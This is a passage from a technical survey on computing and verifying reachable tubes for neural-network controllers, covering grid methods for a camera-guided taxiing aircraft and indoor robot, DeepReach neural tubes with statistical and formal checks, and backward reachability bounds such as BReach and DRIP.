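A network receives the image, the two speeds and the position of the goal, and predicts a nearby waypoint. A conventional planner then computes a smooth path to the waypoint. The robot has access to its exact state but has no map of the furniture. The images come from scans of real buildings at Stanford. The network was trained entirely in simulation, and earlier work showed that it also ran on a real robot without retraining.

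Because the robot has a goal to reach, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a reach-avoid tube, the set of states from which it comes within 0.3 m of the goal without hitting anything first. They treated all other states as unsafe. This is slightly too broad, because it includes states from which the robot neither reaches the goal nor hits anything before time runs out.

The grid had 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 points, about 24 million. The computation took 6.5 days, of which rendering images and running the network took 6. Simulating a trajectory from each point would have taken about 11,000 days, or 30 years, although this estimate extrapolates from only ten trajectories.

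| | Taxiing aircraft | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 5 |
| Grid points | 1,030,301 | 24,087,861 |
| Grid method, total | 6.5 hours | 6.5 days |
| Grid method, per point | 0.023 s | 0.023 s |
| One simulated trajectory | 6 s | 40 s |
| A trajectory from every point | 72 days | 11,150 days |

The last row is the number of grid points multiplied by the time per trajectory. The computing time per grid point is almost the same for both systems, but some of the robot's was avoidable. The camera's view depends on the robot's position and heading but not on its speeds, so the grid contains only 51 × 51 × 21 = 54,621 different views. A program that saved each view could have rendered it once instead of 441 times, though the network would still have had to run at every grid point because the speeds are among its inputs.

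Many of the unsafe states were close to furniture. The robot tried to go around a table or a chair but turned too little and clipped a corner or a leg. The waypoint has to be precise near an obstacle, which also blocks much of the robot's view. When Chakraborty and Bansal started the robot further back from the chairs, it saw more of the free floor and reached the goal.

Narrow gaps caused another group of failures. The robot, which has a circular base 0.2 m in radius, tried to drive through gaps too small for it, between a chair and a table and between a stack of chairs and a wall. It was also unreliable in passages that were wide enough. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest adding depth to the input, since a single colour image gives little information about the width of a gap.

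The robot generally handled hallways well, but in one hallway it turned into the wall. The network had placed its waypoint inside the wall, apparently because that was the shortest way to the goal. When Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured the wall to match another one in the building, the network placed the waypoint on the floor. Elsewhere, the robot drove into a glass door that had only a low wooden frame. The floor was visible through the glass, and the network treated the door as open space.

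For the aircraft, the tube for perfect estimates helped to separate failures caused by the network's errors from those that would have happened anyway. Chakraborty and Bansal did not compute such a tube for the robot. They argue that the robot is fully controllable, so an ideal controller would be safe from every state outside the obstacles. This cannot be quite right if the robot's acceleration is limited, because it then needs some distance to stop, like the braking car. At 0.3 m/s, the speed in the published plots, a robot that can brake at 0.5 m/s² needs 9 cm. A thin layer of states in front of each obstacle may therefore be unsafe even with perfect estimates.

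### The cost of more dimensions

A grid with N values for each of n state variables has Nⁿ points. This exponential growth, called the curse of dimensionality, is why the robot's grid is so much coarser than the aircraft's. If Chakraborty and Bansal had used 101 values for each of the five variables, the grid would have had 10.5 billion points, and the computation would have taken more than seven years at 0.023 s per point. A typical model of a four-rotor drone has about 13 state variables, so even with ten values for each, generating the images alone would take thousands of years.

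A faster solver would do little to shorten the 6.5 hours, because rendering and running the network take nearly all of that time. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard pursuit problem with three state variables on a 101 × 101 × 101 grid in about 0.1 s on one workstation graphics card. Their problem has explicit dynamics and a two-second horizon, so solving the equation for TaxiNet would take somewhat longer, but still only seconds. Their solver handles up to four state variables, and its computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

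Bansal and colleagues describe another way to reduce the computation, which is to split a system into smaller subsystems, solve each separately and combine the results. Researchers have used this method to compute tubes for a drone model with ten state variables. Such a split is harder to find when the controller uses a camera, because the image usually changes with every part of the vehicle's pose, and each command therefore depends on all the pose variables together.

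Outside conditions such as the time of day add less computation than extra state variables if they stay fixed during a run, because each combination of conditions is then a separate problem of the original size. Chakraborty and colleagues give the grid method's computation time as about 19 hours for three times of day and two sky conditions. But a hundred times of day would take about 27 days at 6.5 hours each, and a designer might also want to vary rain, runway wear and camera position.

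In November 2026, *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still described classical reachability as limited to systems with few dimensions because of the curse of dimensionality. Researchers who need more dimensions use neural reachable tubes, which replace the grid with a trained network. For example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) test theirs on systems with 13 and 40 state variables in *Contract2Reach*.

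### What happens between grid points

The solver has no information about the controller between grid points, so it effectively treats the command there as similar to the commands nearby. This is reasonable for a smooth formula but less so for a neural network processing images of a detailed scene. A small change of position can bring a marking into view or change which line the network identifies as the centreline.

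For TaxiNet, one such surprise probably does little damage. Suppose the network's cross-track estimate is wrong by an extra 5 m in only one grid cell. The aircraft crosses the cell in at most 0.3 s, and the error changes its turning rate by about 3.7 degrees per second, so its heading ends up about 1 degree off. The indoor robot is a greater concern. If its 21 headings cover the full circle, they are about 17 degrees apart, and a chair or door frame can enter or leave the camera image between adjacent headings.

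The edges of the grid also introduce error. An aircraft that starts more than 200 m along the runway passes the 250 m mark, where the grid ends, within ten seconds. The solver has no stored controls beyond that point and has to extrapolate. The extrapolation rule can change the size of the tube. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established one on a pursuit problem with four state variables, where the tube reached the edge of the grid. Changing the rule in the established solver shrank its tube by 5.6%.

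A grid tube therefore has errors in unknown directions, so a designer cannot rely on it as an outer approximation. The same problem arises without cameras. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) lists a sufficiently fine grid among the assumptions behind every reachability method of this type. In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) note that the standard solvers generally do not account for the error from the grid, and that the solvers' results become exact only as the spacing shrinks to zero. For one well-studied class of solvers, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the time step. Halving the bound therefore requires a quarter of the time step and, because the two normally shrink together,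 a quarter of the grid spacing. With three state variables, that means 64 times as many images, which would take about 17 days for TaxiNet.

Tabbara and colleagues show what a guaranteed bound on a grid requires. They treat each cell as a whole instead of relying on a single point in it. Their method needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how far apart two nearby states can end up after one time step. If every state in a cell lies within a distance r of its centre, then after one step every one of them lies within L·r of where the centre ends up. The method draws a box of that size and assumes that the system may land in any cell s′ that the box touches. For a fixed controller, the lower bound on the value in cell s becomes

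V_low(s) = min{ l_low(s), min over s′ of V_low(s′) }

where l_low(s) is a lower bound on the signed distance throughout the cell. If V_low is positive, every state in the cell is safe. The remaining cells form an outer approximation of the tube, however coarse the grid. A coarse grid only makes the approximation larger, and the method can split the undecided cells to tighten it. Tabbara and colleagues tried it on systems with up to five state variables.

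With a camera in the loop, L would have to bound how much the network's command can change when the vehicle moves a few centimetres, for every image in between. A simulator that returns one image at a time does not provide this bound. The designer can estimate it from neighbouring grid points, but the estimate misses sudden changes between those points.

A safeguard that needs less computation is to test the finished tube with full simulations from random starting states, rendering every image along the way. A thousand TaxiNet runs would take under two hours at 6 s each. From these runs, the designer could estimate how often the aircraft fails from states that the tube marks as safe, but could not prove that the untested states are safe. The designer could then widen the tube, for instance by treating every state with V below half a metre as unsafe, and repeat the test with new starting states.

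## Computing the tube with a neural network and checking the result

A grid solver needs the controller's command at every grid point, and each new state variable multiplies the number of points. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V̂, an estimate of the value function V. The states where V̂ is zero or less form the neural reachable tube. This network is separate from the learned controller. In the taxiing example, TaxiNet steers the aircraft from camera images, while the DeepReach network uses the aircraft's state to estimate how close that steering will bring it to the runway edge.

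### Training on the value equation

A network usually learns from examples with known answers. Here the answers would be true values of V, which are exactly what the designer lacks. DeepReach instead measures how badly V̂ violates the value equation and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. When Chakraborty and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet in 2024, they added the outside conditions d (time of day and cloud cover) as inputs, so that the network computes V̂(x, d, t). The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

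L_eq = | min{ D_t V̂ + ∇V̂·f(x, û), l(x) − V̂ } |

L_end = | V̂(x, d, T) − l(x) |

L = L_eq + λ L_end

As in the grid method, û is the turning rate that TaxiNet returns for the image at state x under conditions d. L_eq is zero wherever V̂ satisfies the value equation, and L_end is zero wherever V̂ equals the signed distance at the end of the horizon. The number λ balances the two terms (Bansal and Tomlin apply it to L_eq instead). Chakraborty and colleagues print L_eq without the absolute value, which must be a mistake, because training could then lower the loss without limit by making the expression more negative.

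The end condition is necessary because some useless functions satisfy the equation perfectly. If V̂ is −20 m everywhere, for example, all its slopes are zero and l − V̂ is positive across the runway, so L_eq is zero. The tube would then contain every state, but L_end rules out this solution.

The method needs no grid because a network is a formula, so software can compute the slopes D_t V̂ and ∇V̂ exactly at any single point. A grid solver has to compare neighbouring points to get them. The training points can therefore lie anywhere, and the size of the network depends on how complicated V is and only indirectly on the number of state variables.

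The slopes have to be accurate, so DeepReach uses sine functions inside the network. The more common ReLU units produce a function made of flat pieces, so its slope jumps from one piece to the next. In Bansal and Tomlin's tests, networks with ReLU and two other standard units had errors about ten times larger. Training starts with the end condition alone and then gradually extends the range of times backwards from T, much as a grid solver works backwards.

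Bansal and Tomlin report training times of 16 hours for a pursuit problem with three state variables, 17 hours for six, 20 hours for nine and 25 hours for ten. A grid solver can handle the three-variable problem without a network, and Bansal and Tomlin used one to check their result. For nine or ten variables, a grid of useful resolution is infeasible. The six-variable problem is the same pursuit as the three-variable one, written in different coordinates, and its value function is no more complicated, so the small increase in training time between them is weak evidence that the method scales well.

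### The TaxiNet tubes

For TaxiNet, Chakraborty and colleagues sampled states up to 15 m on either side of the centreline on the Grant County runway, 100 to 250 m along it, with headings within 30 degrees of straight ahead. The value network has three layers of 512 units and covers a horizon of 10 s. Training used about a million samples, each with its own image and turning rate. The turning rate does not depend on time, so training can reuse each stored sample at any time within the horizon.

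The whole computation took about 15 hours. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate about 19 hours for a grid and 70 days for simulating a trajectory from every sample. Training took only 2 of the 15 hours. Most of the rest was spent rendering images and running TaxiNet, which the grid method also has to do, so the network saved little time over the grid on this problem. They expect the gap to widen with more state variables, which is plausible, but they did not test this with a camera in the loop.

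They also tried to train one network for all five runways in their study. Training was unstable, which they attribute to the very different features of the runways, so they trained a separate network for each. Treating the surroundings as an extra input worked for time of day and cloud but not for location, so a sixth airport would need new images and a new network.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not certify these tubes. The statistical guarantee in their paper covers the detector that classifies camera images. The evidence for the tubes is that they revealed the same kinds of failure as the earlier grid computation, and that simulated runs from selected states behaved as predicted. This is enough for finding failures, because a simulation can confirm each one, but not for declaring the remaining states safe.

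### Why a small loss proves little

The training loss is an average over sampled points, so it can be low even if V̂ is badly wrong in a small region, for example where one runway marking comes into view. It also cannot reach zero everywhere when V has kinks, because a network built from sines is smooth and rounds them off.

The loss also penalises errors in both directions equally, although only a V̂ that is too high makes unsafe states look safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared a DeepReach network with the known answer for a two-aircraft pursuit with six state variables and found that V̂ was too high at about half of the states.

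Small violations of the equation also add up over the horizon. Suppose that V̂ never exceeds the signed distance l and that, at every state and time,

D_t V̂ + ∇V̂·f ≥ −ρ

The left side is the rate at which V̂ changes along the system's path, so V̂ falls by at most ρ per second. The present V̂ is therefore at most ρ(T − t) above its value at any later moment, and that later value is no more than the signed distance there. This holds at the moment of closest approach as well, which gives

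V̂(x, t) ≤ V(x, t) + ρ(T − t)

With ρ = 0.1 m/s and a ten-second horizon, V̂ could be 1 m too high. An aircraft that will end up half a metre off the runway could have a V̂ of +0.5 m.

The same inequality provides a correction. A monitor that treats every state with V̂ ≤ ρ(T − t) as unsafe misses no state in the true tube, provided ρ holds everywhere the path goes, including between the training samples. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives a similar correction for the probability of reaching a set. It adds that on a bounded region, the bounds must also hold along the region's sides. For TaxiNet, this requirement affects aircraft that taxi past the 250 m mark within the horizon.

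### Checking the tube by simulation

A designer can also test the tube directly, without using the equation. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, draw N random states whose V̂ is above a threshold c and simulate a run from each. If any run fails, they raise c to the highest V̂ among the failed starting states and draw N new states above it. They stop when a batch produces no failures, which in their experience takes three or four rounds. The monitor then treats only states with V̂ above the final c as safe.

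The guarantee involves two small probabilities. ε is the largest share of the states above the threshold that may still be unsafe, and β is the chance that an unlucky draw makes the guarantee false. Lin and Bansal require

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. If more than 0.1% of the states above the threshold were unsafe, that many random draws would almost certainly include an unsafe one. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so a system with nine variables needs no more runs than one with three.

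Lin and Bansal studied best-control tubes, so they simulated the safety controller that steers in the direction that increases V̂ fastest. Checking TaxiNet's fixed-controller tube would require simulating TaxiNet itself and rendering an image at every step. At 6 s per run, one batch of 75,683 runs would take a little over five days, compared with 15 hours for computing the tube.

The threshold also measures how good the network is. For a car avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 0.25 m, Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training early and needed a threshold of 0.3728 m, larger than the obstacle's radius. After full training, the threshold was −0.0016 m, so they could shrink the tube slightly. For three cars avoiding one another, with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. In another million runs from the remaining states, about five failed, far fewer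 than the guarantee allows.

Much of the lost volume comes from using one threshold for all states. In the example with too little training, the errors were concentrated near one heading, but the correction enlarged the tube at every heading. Lin and Bansal sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and gave each group its own threshold, which increased the certified safe volume by 35%.

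One stray failure can also force the threshold up a long way. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among the N runs, provided that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if a share ε of the states is unsafe. If this probability is tiny and the designer sees only k failures, the true share is almost certainly below ε. With no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. The earlier example then needs 36,823 runs, about half as many. A designer of a TaxiNet monitor who accepts 1% unsafe states at 99.9% confidence needs 688 runs without a failure, which take just over an hour.

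For the three cars, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs. Accepting these failures lowered the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% and raised the certified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. They derived the formula from scenario optimization, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample of them. They also showed that conformal prediction, a machine learning method that sets thresholds by ranking errors on held-out data, gives the same result.

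The simulated runs can also improve the network. Lin and Bansal retrained V̂ on the smallest distances that occurred in simulation, with a thousand times more weight on errors that made a state look too safe. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, the original network had no certifiable safe set at ε = 10⁻⁴. After retraining, the certified set filled 0.19 of the state space. The gain for the three cars was small, from 0.782 to 0.800.

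Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one weakens these guarantees, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) uses a multiple-hypothesis test that covers a whole family of thresholds at once, so the designer can choose the largest certified set afterwards. The method also accounts for disturbances without simulating them. If a disturbance can push the robot at most r metres off its undisturbed path by a given time, the method treats the robot as r metres closer to every obstacle and r metres further from its goal. This requires knowing r in advance and assumes that the robot replays the controls from the undisturbed run.

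A correct statistical guarantee can still be weak for a monitor, because the share ε is an average over the whole set that passes as safe, usually with every state equally likely. The monitor hands over control at the edge of the tube, where a small error in V̂ can misclassify a state. Suppose ε is 0.1% and the states where handovers happen make up 1% of the set. If all the unsafe states lie there, one handover state in ten is unsafe, and the guarantee still holds. The designer can reduce this risk by sampling separately near the edge. The runs also test the system only as the simulator represents it.

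### Proving a worst-case bound

A proof can remove the averaging, since it covers every state in a region. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use an automatic solver that searches for any state and time at which the network violates the end condition by more than ρ₁ or the value equation by more than ρ₂. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network on samples near it. If the solver establishes that none exists, then throughout the region

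|V̂ − V| ≤ ρ₁ + ρ₂(T − t)

Raising the threshold from zero to this bound gives an outer approximation of the tube, and lowering it from zero by the same amount gives an inner approximation.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrated the method on a system with only two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with 16 units. The solver needed 1,367 s to prove an error bound of 0.30. It found a counterexample to a bound of 0.27 in 22 s. After the network was retrained, the solver proved that bound in 2,735 s. The best bound, 0.243, took 5,537 s, and further training could not reach the next target of 0.2187.

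A bound of 0.243 is loose for this example. The calculation starts from the disc x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 ≤ 0, and raising the threshold by 0.243 would enlarge its area by almost half. The solver also limits the size of the network, because every extra unit complicates the formula the solver has to analyse.

Other tools can handle larger networks. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) derives error bounds for related equations in control and checks them with α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The example uses a network of 400 units for a pendulum with two state variables. Larger networks gave tighter bounds but took longer to verify, and the paper describes certification in higher dimensions as still challenging.

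Size is one obstacle to a proof of this kind for TaxiNet. Another is that the proof needs a formula for the camera S, which a simulator does not provide.

### Training the network to err towards danger

Correcting a finished network can waste a lot of safe volume, so Givens and colleagues change the training itself. They write the value function as

V̂ = l(x) − (T − t)·p(x, t)

where p is a network output that is always positive. V̂ then never exceeds the signed distance, and it equals l exactly at time T, so the end condition needs no loss of its own. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, subtracts a non-negative correction in the same way, on systems with up to 13 state variables. Whatever the network's errors, V̂ is never positive inside a known obstacle. This is much less than a guarantee on the tube. For the braking car,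 it would rule out only positions at or beyond the wall, whereas the learned controller's tube begins 12.5 m before it.

To cover the rest of the tube, Givens and colleagues train the network to satisfy

D_t V̂ + ∇V̂·f ≥ m

where m is a small positive margin. By the argument above, V̂ cannot be too high if the left side is never negative, so the network can miss its target by up to m and still err on the safe side. The exact solution of the equation with the margin is at most m(T − t) below the true value. For problems with control and disturbance, ∇V̂·f stands for its value under the best control and the worst disturbance.

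If training penalises only unsafe errors, a network can avoid the penalty by marking every state as unsafe. A version trained without a safeguard did this. When it controlled an aircraft in a pursuit, 35% of the runs ended in collision, compared with 18% when nothing intervened, probably because the slopes of its V̂ no longer pointed away from danger. Givens and colleagues prevent this with a loss term that keeps V̂ close to either the signed distance or the margin.

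They compared their method, ConDR, with DeepReach on four problems with a one-second horizon. In the table, a violation is a sampled point where V̂ exceeds l or breaks the safe-side inequality with m = 0. The corrected tube figure is the share of the state space inside the tube after they raised the threshold to allow for the violations.

| Problem | State variables | Violations, DeepReach | Violations, ConDR | Corrected tube, DeepReach | Corrected tube, ConDR |
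|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 25% | 1% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 52% | 3% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 49% | 3% | 37.9% | 24.7% |
| Four-rotor drone | 13 | 49% | 3% | 12.4% | 7.1% |

The true tube is known for the two aircraft problems, where it fills 8.6% and 7.4% of the state space. ConDR's corrected tubes are about 12% and 28% larger than the true tubes, and DeepReach's are about 34% and 75% larger.

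Givens and colleagues also let each network take over from a simple controller whenever V̂ was zero or less. With three vehicles, 15.5% of runs ended in collision without intervention, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. For the drone, the figures were 8.5%, 8.1% and 5.2%. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since nobody had verified that the starting states were safe.

The corrected tubes are still not proven to be outer approximations. Givens and colleagues estimated the size of the violations from 200,000 random points, which gives a bound that holds at 99% of points with 99.9% confidence. The correction requires a bound at every point, because a single path passes through many states and may include some of the remaining 1%.

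## Guaranteed outer bounds on the tube of a neural network controller

A designer has to check a neural reachable tube after training, and the available checks either allow a small share of unsafe states or work only for very small problems. Other methods need no such check because they compute boxes, or other simple shapes, that provably contain the tube. These methods need a formula for every part of the control loop, so researchers have mostly applied them to controllers that read the state instead of a camera image.

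In discrete time, the next state is x_{t+1} = p(x_t, u_t), where the network π gives the command u_t = π(x_t). A backprojection set, as Rober and colleagues call it, is the set of states from which the network's commands bring the system into a target set after a given number of steps. When the target is the failure set, the tube is the union of the failure set and the backprojection sets for all steps up to the horizon. If each set is enclosed in a box, a monitor only has to compare the current state with the sides of the boxes. With six state variables and six steps, that takes at most 72 comparisons.

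Checking states only at discrete time steps can miss a failure, because a fast system could cross a thin failure set between steps. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by also bounding the states that the system passes through between controller updates. The methods below check only the states at each step.

### Why sets do not run backwards through a network

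*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) points out that forward and backward analysis differ only by a change of variables for systems without a neural network. With a network in the loop, backward analysis requires finding every input that produces a given output, and there may be infinitely many. For example, a ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an output of 0 could come from any input that is zero or negative.

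The weight matrices cause a similar problem. If a layer adds its two inputs, an output of 5 could come from (5, 0), (0, 5) or (100, −95). Even a square weight matrix may have no inverse. Some researchers train networks that are invertible by design, but Rober and colleagues wanted a method for ordinary networks.

### Bounding the set with linear programs

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) introduced a method for bounding the backprojection set without inverting the network, for systems with linear dynamics. The method finds a region that must contain the set, runs a standard forward analysis of the network over that region, and then searches the region for states that could lead to the target.

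A robot on a line is enough to show the steps. Its position changes by x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, its controls lie between −1 and 1, and the failure set is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The controller is a network with a single ReLU unit:

π(x) = max(0, x) − 1

The first step finds the states from which at least one allowed control reaches the failure set, without using the network. Rober and colleagues call this the backreachable set, and here it runs from −1 to 2.

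The second step bounds the network over that region with linear functions. The ReLU curve lies above the line x, and below the straight line that joins its values at −1 and 2, so

x − 1 ≤ π(x) ≤ (2x − 1)/3

For larger networks, a method called CROWN derives such bounds layer by layer.

The third step finds the smallest and largest x in the region for which some control between the two bounds leads to the failure set. Each search is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which solvers handle quickly. The answers are 0.2 and 1. This interval contains the true backprojection set, which runs from 0.5 to 1. It also includes points such as x = 0.3, where the bounds allow a control of −0.2, which would move the robot to 0.1, inside the failure set. The network's actual command there is −0.7, which moves the robot safely to −0.4.

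The interval from 0.2 to 1 lies inside the failure set, so no state outside that set can lead into it in one step. Therefore none can do so in any number of steps, and the designer can stop there with an unlimited horizon.

With several state variables, each has a minimum and a maximum, which together give a box. Linear bounds fit a curved function poorly over a large region, so Rober and colleagues divide the backreachable set into cells and bound the network separately in each. For n state variables, r cells and τ steps, the number of linear programs is

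N = 2·n·r·τ

They applied the method to a linear model of a four-rotor drone with six state variables, a network with two layers of 20 units, and a horizon of six steps. With 750 cells, the formula gives 2·6·750·6 = 54,000 linear programs. The coarsest uniform division that proved safety cuts each variable's range into five equal parts, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells and 1,125,000 linear programs.

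The 750 cells come from guided partitioning. The algorithm first samples states, simulates them and draws a box Q around those that reach the target. It then splits the cells that extend furthest beyond Q, since the final box has to contain Q anyway and splitting cells inside it would gain nothing. It stops splitting any cell from which the target cannot be reached. Skipping programs that cannot change the result and passing programs to the solver more efficiently cut the computation from 3,796 s to 1,365 s. Adding guided partitioning cut it to 28 s, making it almost 50 times faster.

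The drone's one-step box lay inside the failure set, so this proof also needed only one step. But the failure set includes only states in which each velocity component is between −1 and 1, so the proof does not cover a drone that enters the obstacle faster than that.

### Where the slack accumulates

Bounding sets with boxes can be very imprecise even without a network. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state by 45 degrees at each step and the target is an upright square of area 1. One step back, the exact set is the same square rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has area 2. If the analysis uses this box as the next target, the area doubles at each further step and reaches 32 after five steps. If it instead keeps the equations of all five steps and draws one box at the end, that box has area 2.

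Rober and colleagues call the step-by-step method "concrete" and the method that keeps all the equations "symbolic". In the symbolic method, a state counts as dangerous only if a whole chain of later states and controls, consistent with the bounds, leads from it to the target. Its optimisation problems grow with every step, so a compromise is to take a few concrete steps, then a symbolic one, and repeat.

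The first test system has two state variables, position and speed, and a network with two layers of five units. After five steps, the original concrete method produced a box whose excess area was 24.5 times the area of the smallest possible box. HyBReach-LP, which uses the equations of all steps, reduced this ratio to 4.68 in about the same computing time (0.84 s). An older variant that refines the sets in a second pass reduced it to 2.97 in 1.43 s.

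Finer cells reduce the slack from the linear bounds but not the slack from the boxes. Some error remained with 100 × 100 cells, because a chain of states could pass through corners of the intermediate boxes that lie outside the true sets.

### An obstacle with two ways round

Slack also determines which direction of analysis works. Rober and colleagues tested this on the robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. The obstacle is a square from −1 to 1 on both axes, and the robot starts in a smaller square centred five units to its left. The network, which has two layers of ten neurons, imitates a velocity field that flows around the obstacle.

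When the starting square lay entirely above the centreline, every path went over the obstacle, and forward analysis proved the robot safe. When the square straddled the centreline, some paths went over the obstacle and others under it. The forward method, which took 0.5 s, enclosed all the paths in a single convex set that also covered the obstacle, so it could not certify the robot as safe. The backward method took 2.0 s with 12 cells and certified the robot, because its boxes stayed close to the obstacle and well away from the starting square.

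A designer could make the forward method work by splitting the starting square, but only along the exact line where the network switches sides. Backward analysis does not require the designer to know where that line is. It also responds to real faults. When Rober and colleagues trained a network that steered some states into the obstacle, the boxes from the backward analysis grew until they covered the starting square.

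### Nonlinear dynamics

Linear programs cannot describe dynamics that contain products or sines. BReach-MILP, the nonlinear version of the method, therefore places piecewise-linear bounds above and below each nonlinear function. It then solves mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables select which piece of each bound applies and encode whether each ReLU unit is on or off. The encoding of the network is exact, so the slack now comes from the bounds on the dynamics and from the boxes.

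This exact representation can take a long time to solve, because the solver may have to try many combinations of on and off units. A unit adds to the number of combinations only if its input can have either sign in the region under study. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses another exact representation for networks with memory, and its complexity also grows with the number of such units. The paper therefore includes a looser version that replaces some ReLU curves with triangles around them.

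Rober and colleagues repeated the obstacle test with a robot that receives a speed and a heading, which makes the dynamics nonlinear. They certified it over nine steps, but the boxes unexpectedly moved away to the right of the obstacle instead of staying close to it. Simulations started inside the first box confirmed that the robot drives left into the obstacle from some states to the right.

The cause was how the network represents angles. Headings ran from 0 to 2π, and both of these values point right. The network commanded a heading near 0 just above the centreline and near 2π just below it. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it must command π, which points left, somewhere in the thin strip of states between them. Random tests could easily miss a strip this thin. The robot in the test started on the left of the obstacle and was not affected. With headings from −π to π, the same fault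 would have appeared on the left, where the boxes would have reached the starting square.

### Refining the region

The bounds in the line example were loose because the first pass analysed the network over the whole backreachable set, from −1 to 2. After that pass, the designer knows that the true set lies between 0.2 and 1. The ReLU unit is always on in that interval, so the network bounds computed there are exact, and a second pass that uses them returns exactly 0.5 to 1.

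*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) turned this idea into an algorithm. Each pass bounds the closed loop over the previous outer set and intersects the result with that set, so the outer set can only shrink and always contains the true set. *DRIP* also replaced boxes with polytopes, whose flat sides can face any direction, and took those directions from the sides of the target.

On the test system with position and speed, DRIP reduced the error 371-fold compared with the original method of Rober and colleagues, in a similar computing time of about 0.3 s. On the linear obstacle problem, 15 passes shrank the one-step set until it fitted inside the obstacle, which proves that the robot never hits the obstacle from any starting point outside it. However, the polytopes can gain sides with every pass and every step, and in the worst case the number of sides grows exponentially with the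 number of steps. The algorithm also covers only linear dynamics.

Akinwande and colleagues extended refinement to nonlinear dynamics in their FaBRIC paper (March 2026). Their algorithm, DRiPy, starts from the whole operating domain and needs no limits on the controls. It encodes the network and the dynamics over the domain, solves mixed-integer programs for the smallest and largest value of each state variable, and makes the resulting box the new domain. It repeats this until a pass shrinks the volume by less than about 1%, up to a maximum of ten passes. To bound the dynamics, it uses a technique from *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) that assigns a lower and an upper value to each point of a grid and joins these values into two faceted surfaces, with the true function between them. *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) still named these enclosures as the basis of the best solvers of this type.

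The experiments use three standard benchmarks:

- TORA is an actuated cart with four state variables. Its networks have three hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 units.
- The unicycle is a simple car model with four state variables, steered by one hidden layer of 250, 500 or 1,000 units.
- The attitude benchmark controls the orientation of an aircraft. It has six state variables and three hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 units.

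The baseline is the mixed-integer method of Rober and colleagues, which the FaBRIC paper calls HyBReach-MILP. The table gives computing times and outer-set volumes for the medium-sized networks after five backward steps.

| | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, no refinement | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.139 | 2.6 s, volume 0.157 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
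| Attitude | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

For the attitude problem, the operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. The baseline's set fills 63% of it and the refined set fills 0.02%, so a monitor using the baseline's set would sound the alarm in most states.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the baseline, which often reached the limit of 900 s per solver call. Its sets remain valid outer approximations in those cases but are looser than they would be with more time. Akinwande and colleagues also had to give it coarser bounds on the attitude dynamics because it otherwise ran out of time altogether. They do not report the volumes of the true sets, so the table shows which method is tighter but not how much larger the tightest sets are than the true ones.

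### States that may fail and states that must succeed

With disturbances, one state can have several possible futures. In the braking example, a car under the learned controller at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop on a dry road and up to 14.3 m on a wet one. If the car is 13 m from the wall, it may hit it, depending on the road, and at 12 m it will hit it even on a dry road.

In Akinwande and colleagues' terms, both positions are in the wall's may-reach set, but only the second is in its must-reach set. A monitor needs an outer approximation of the failure set's may-reach set, while proving that the system reaches a goal requires an inner approximation of the goal's must-reach set.

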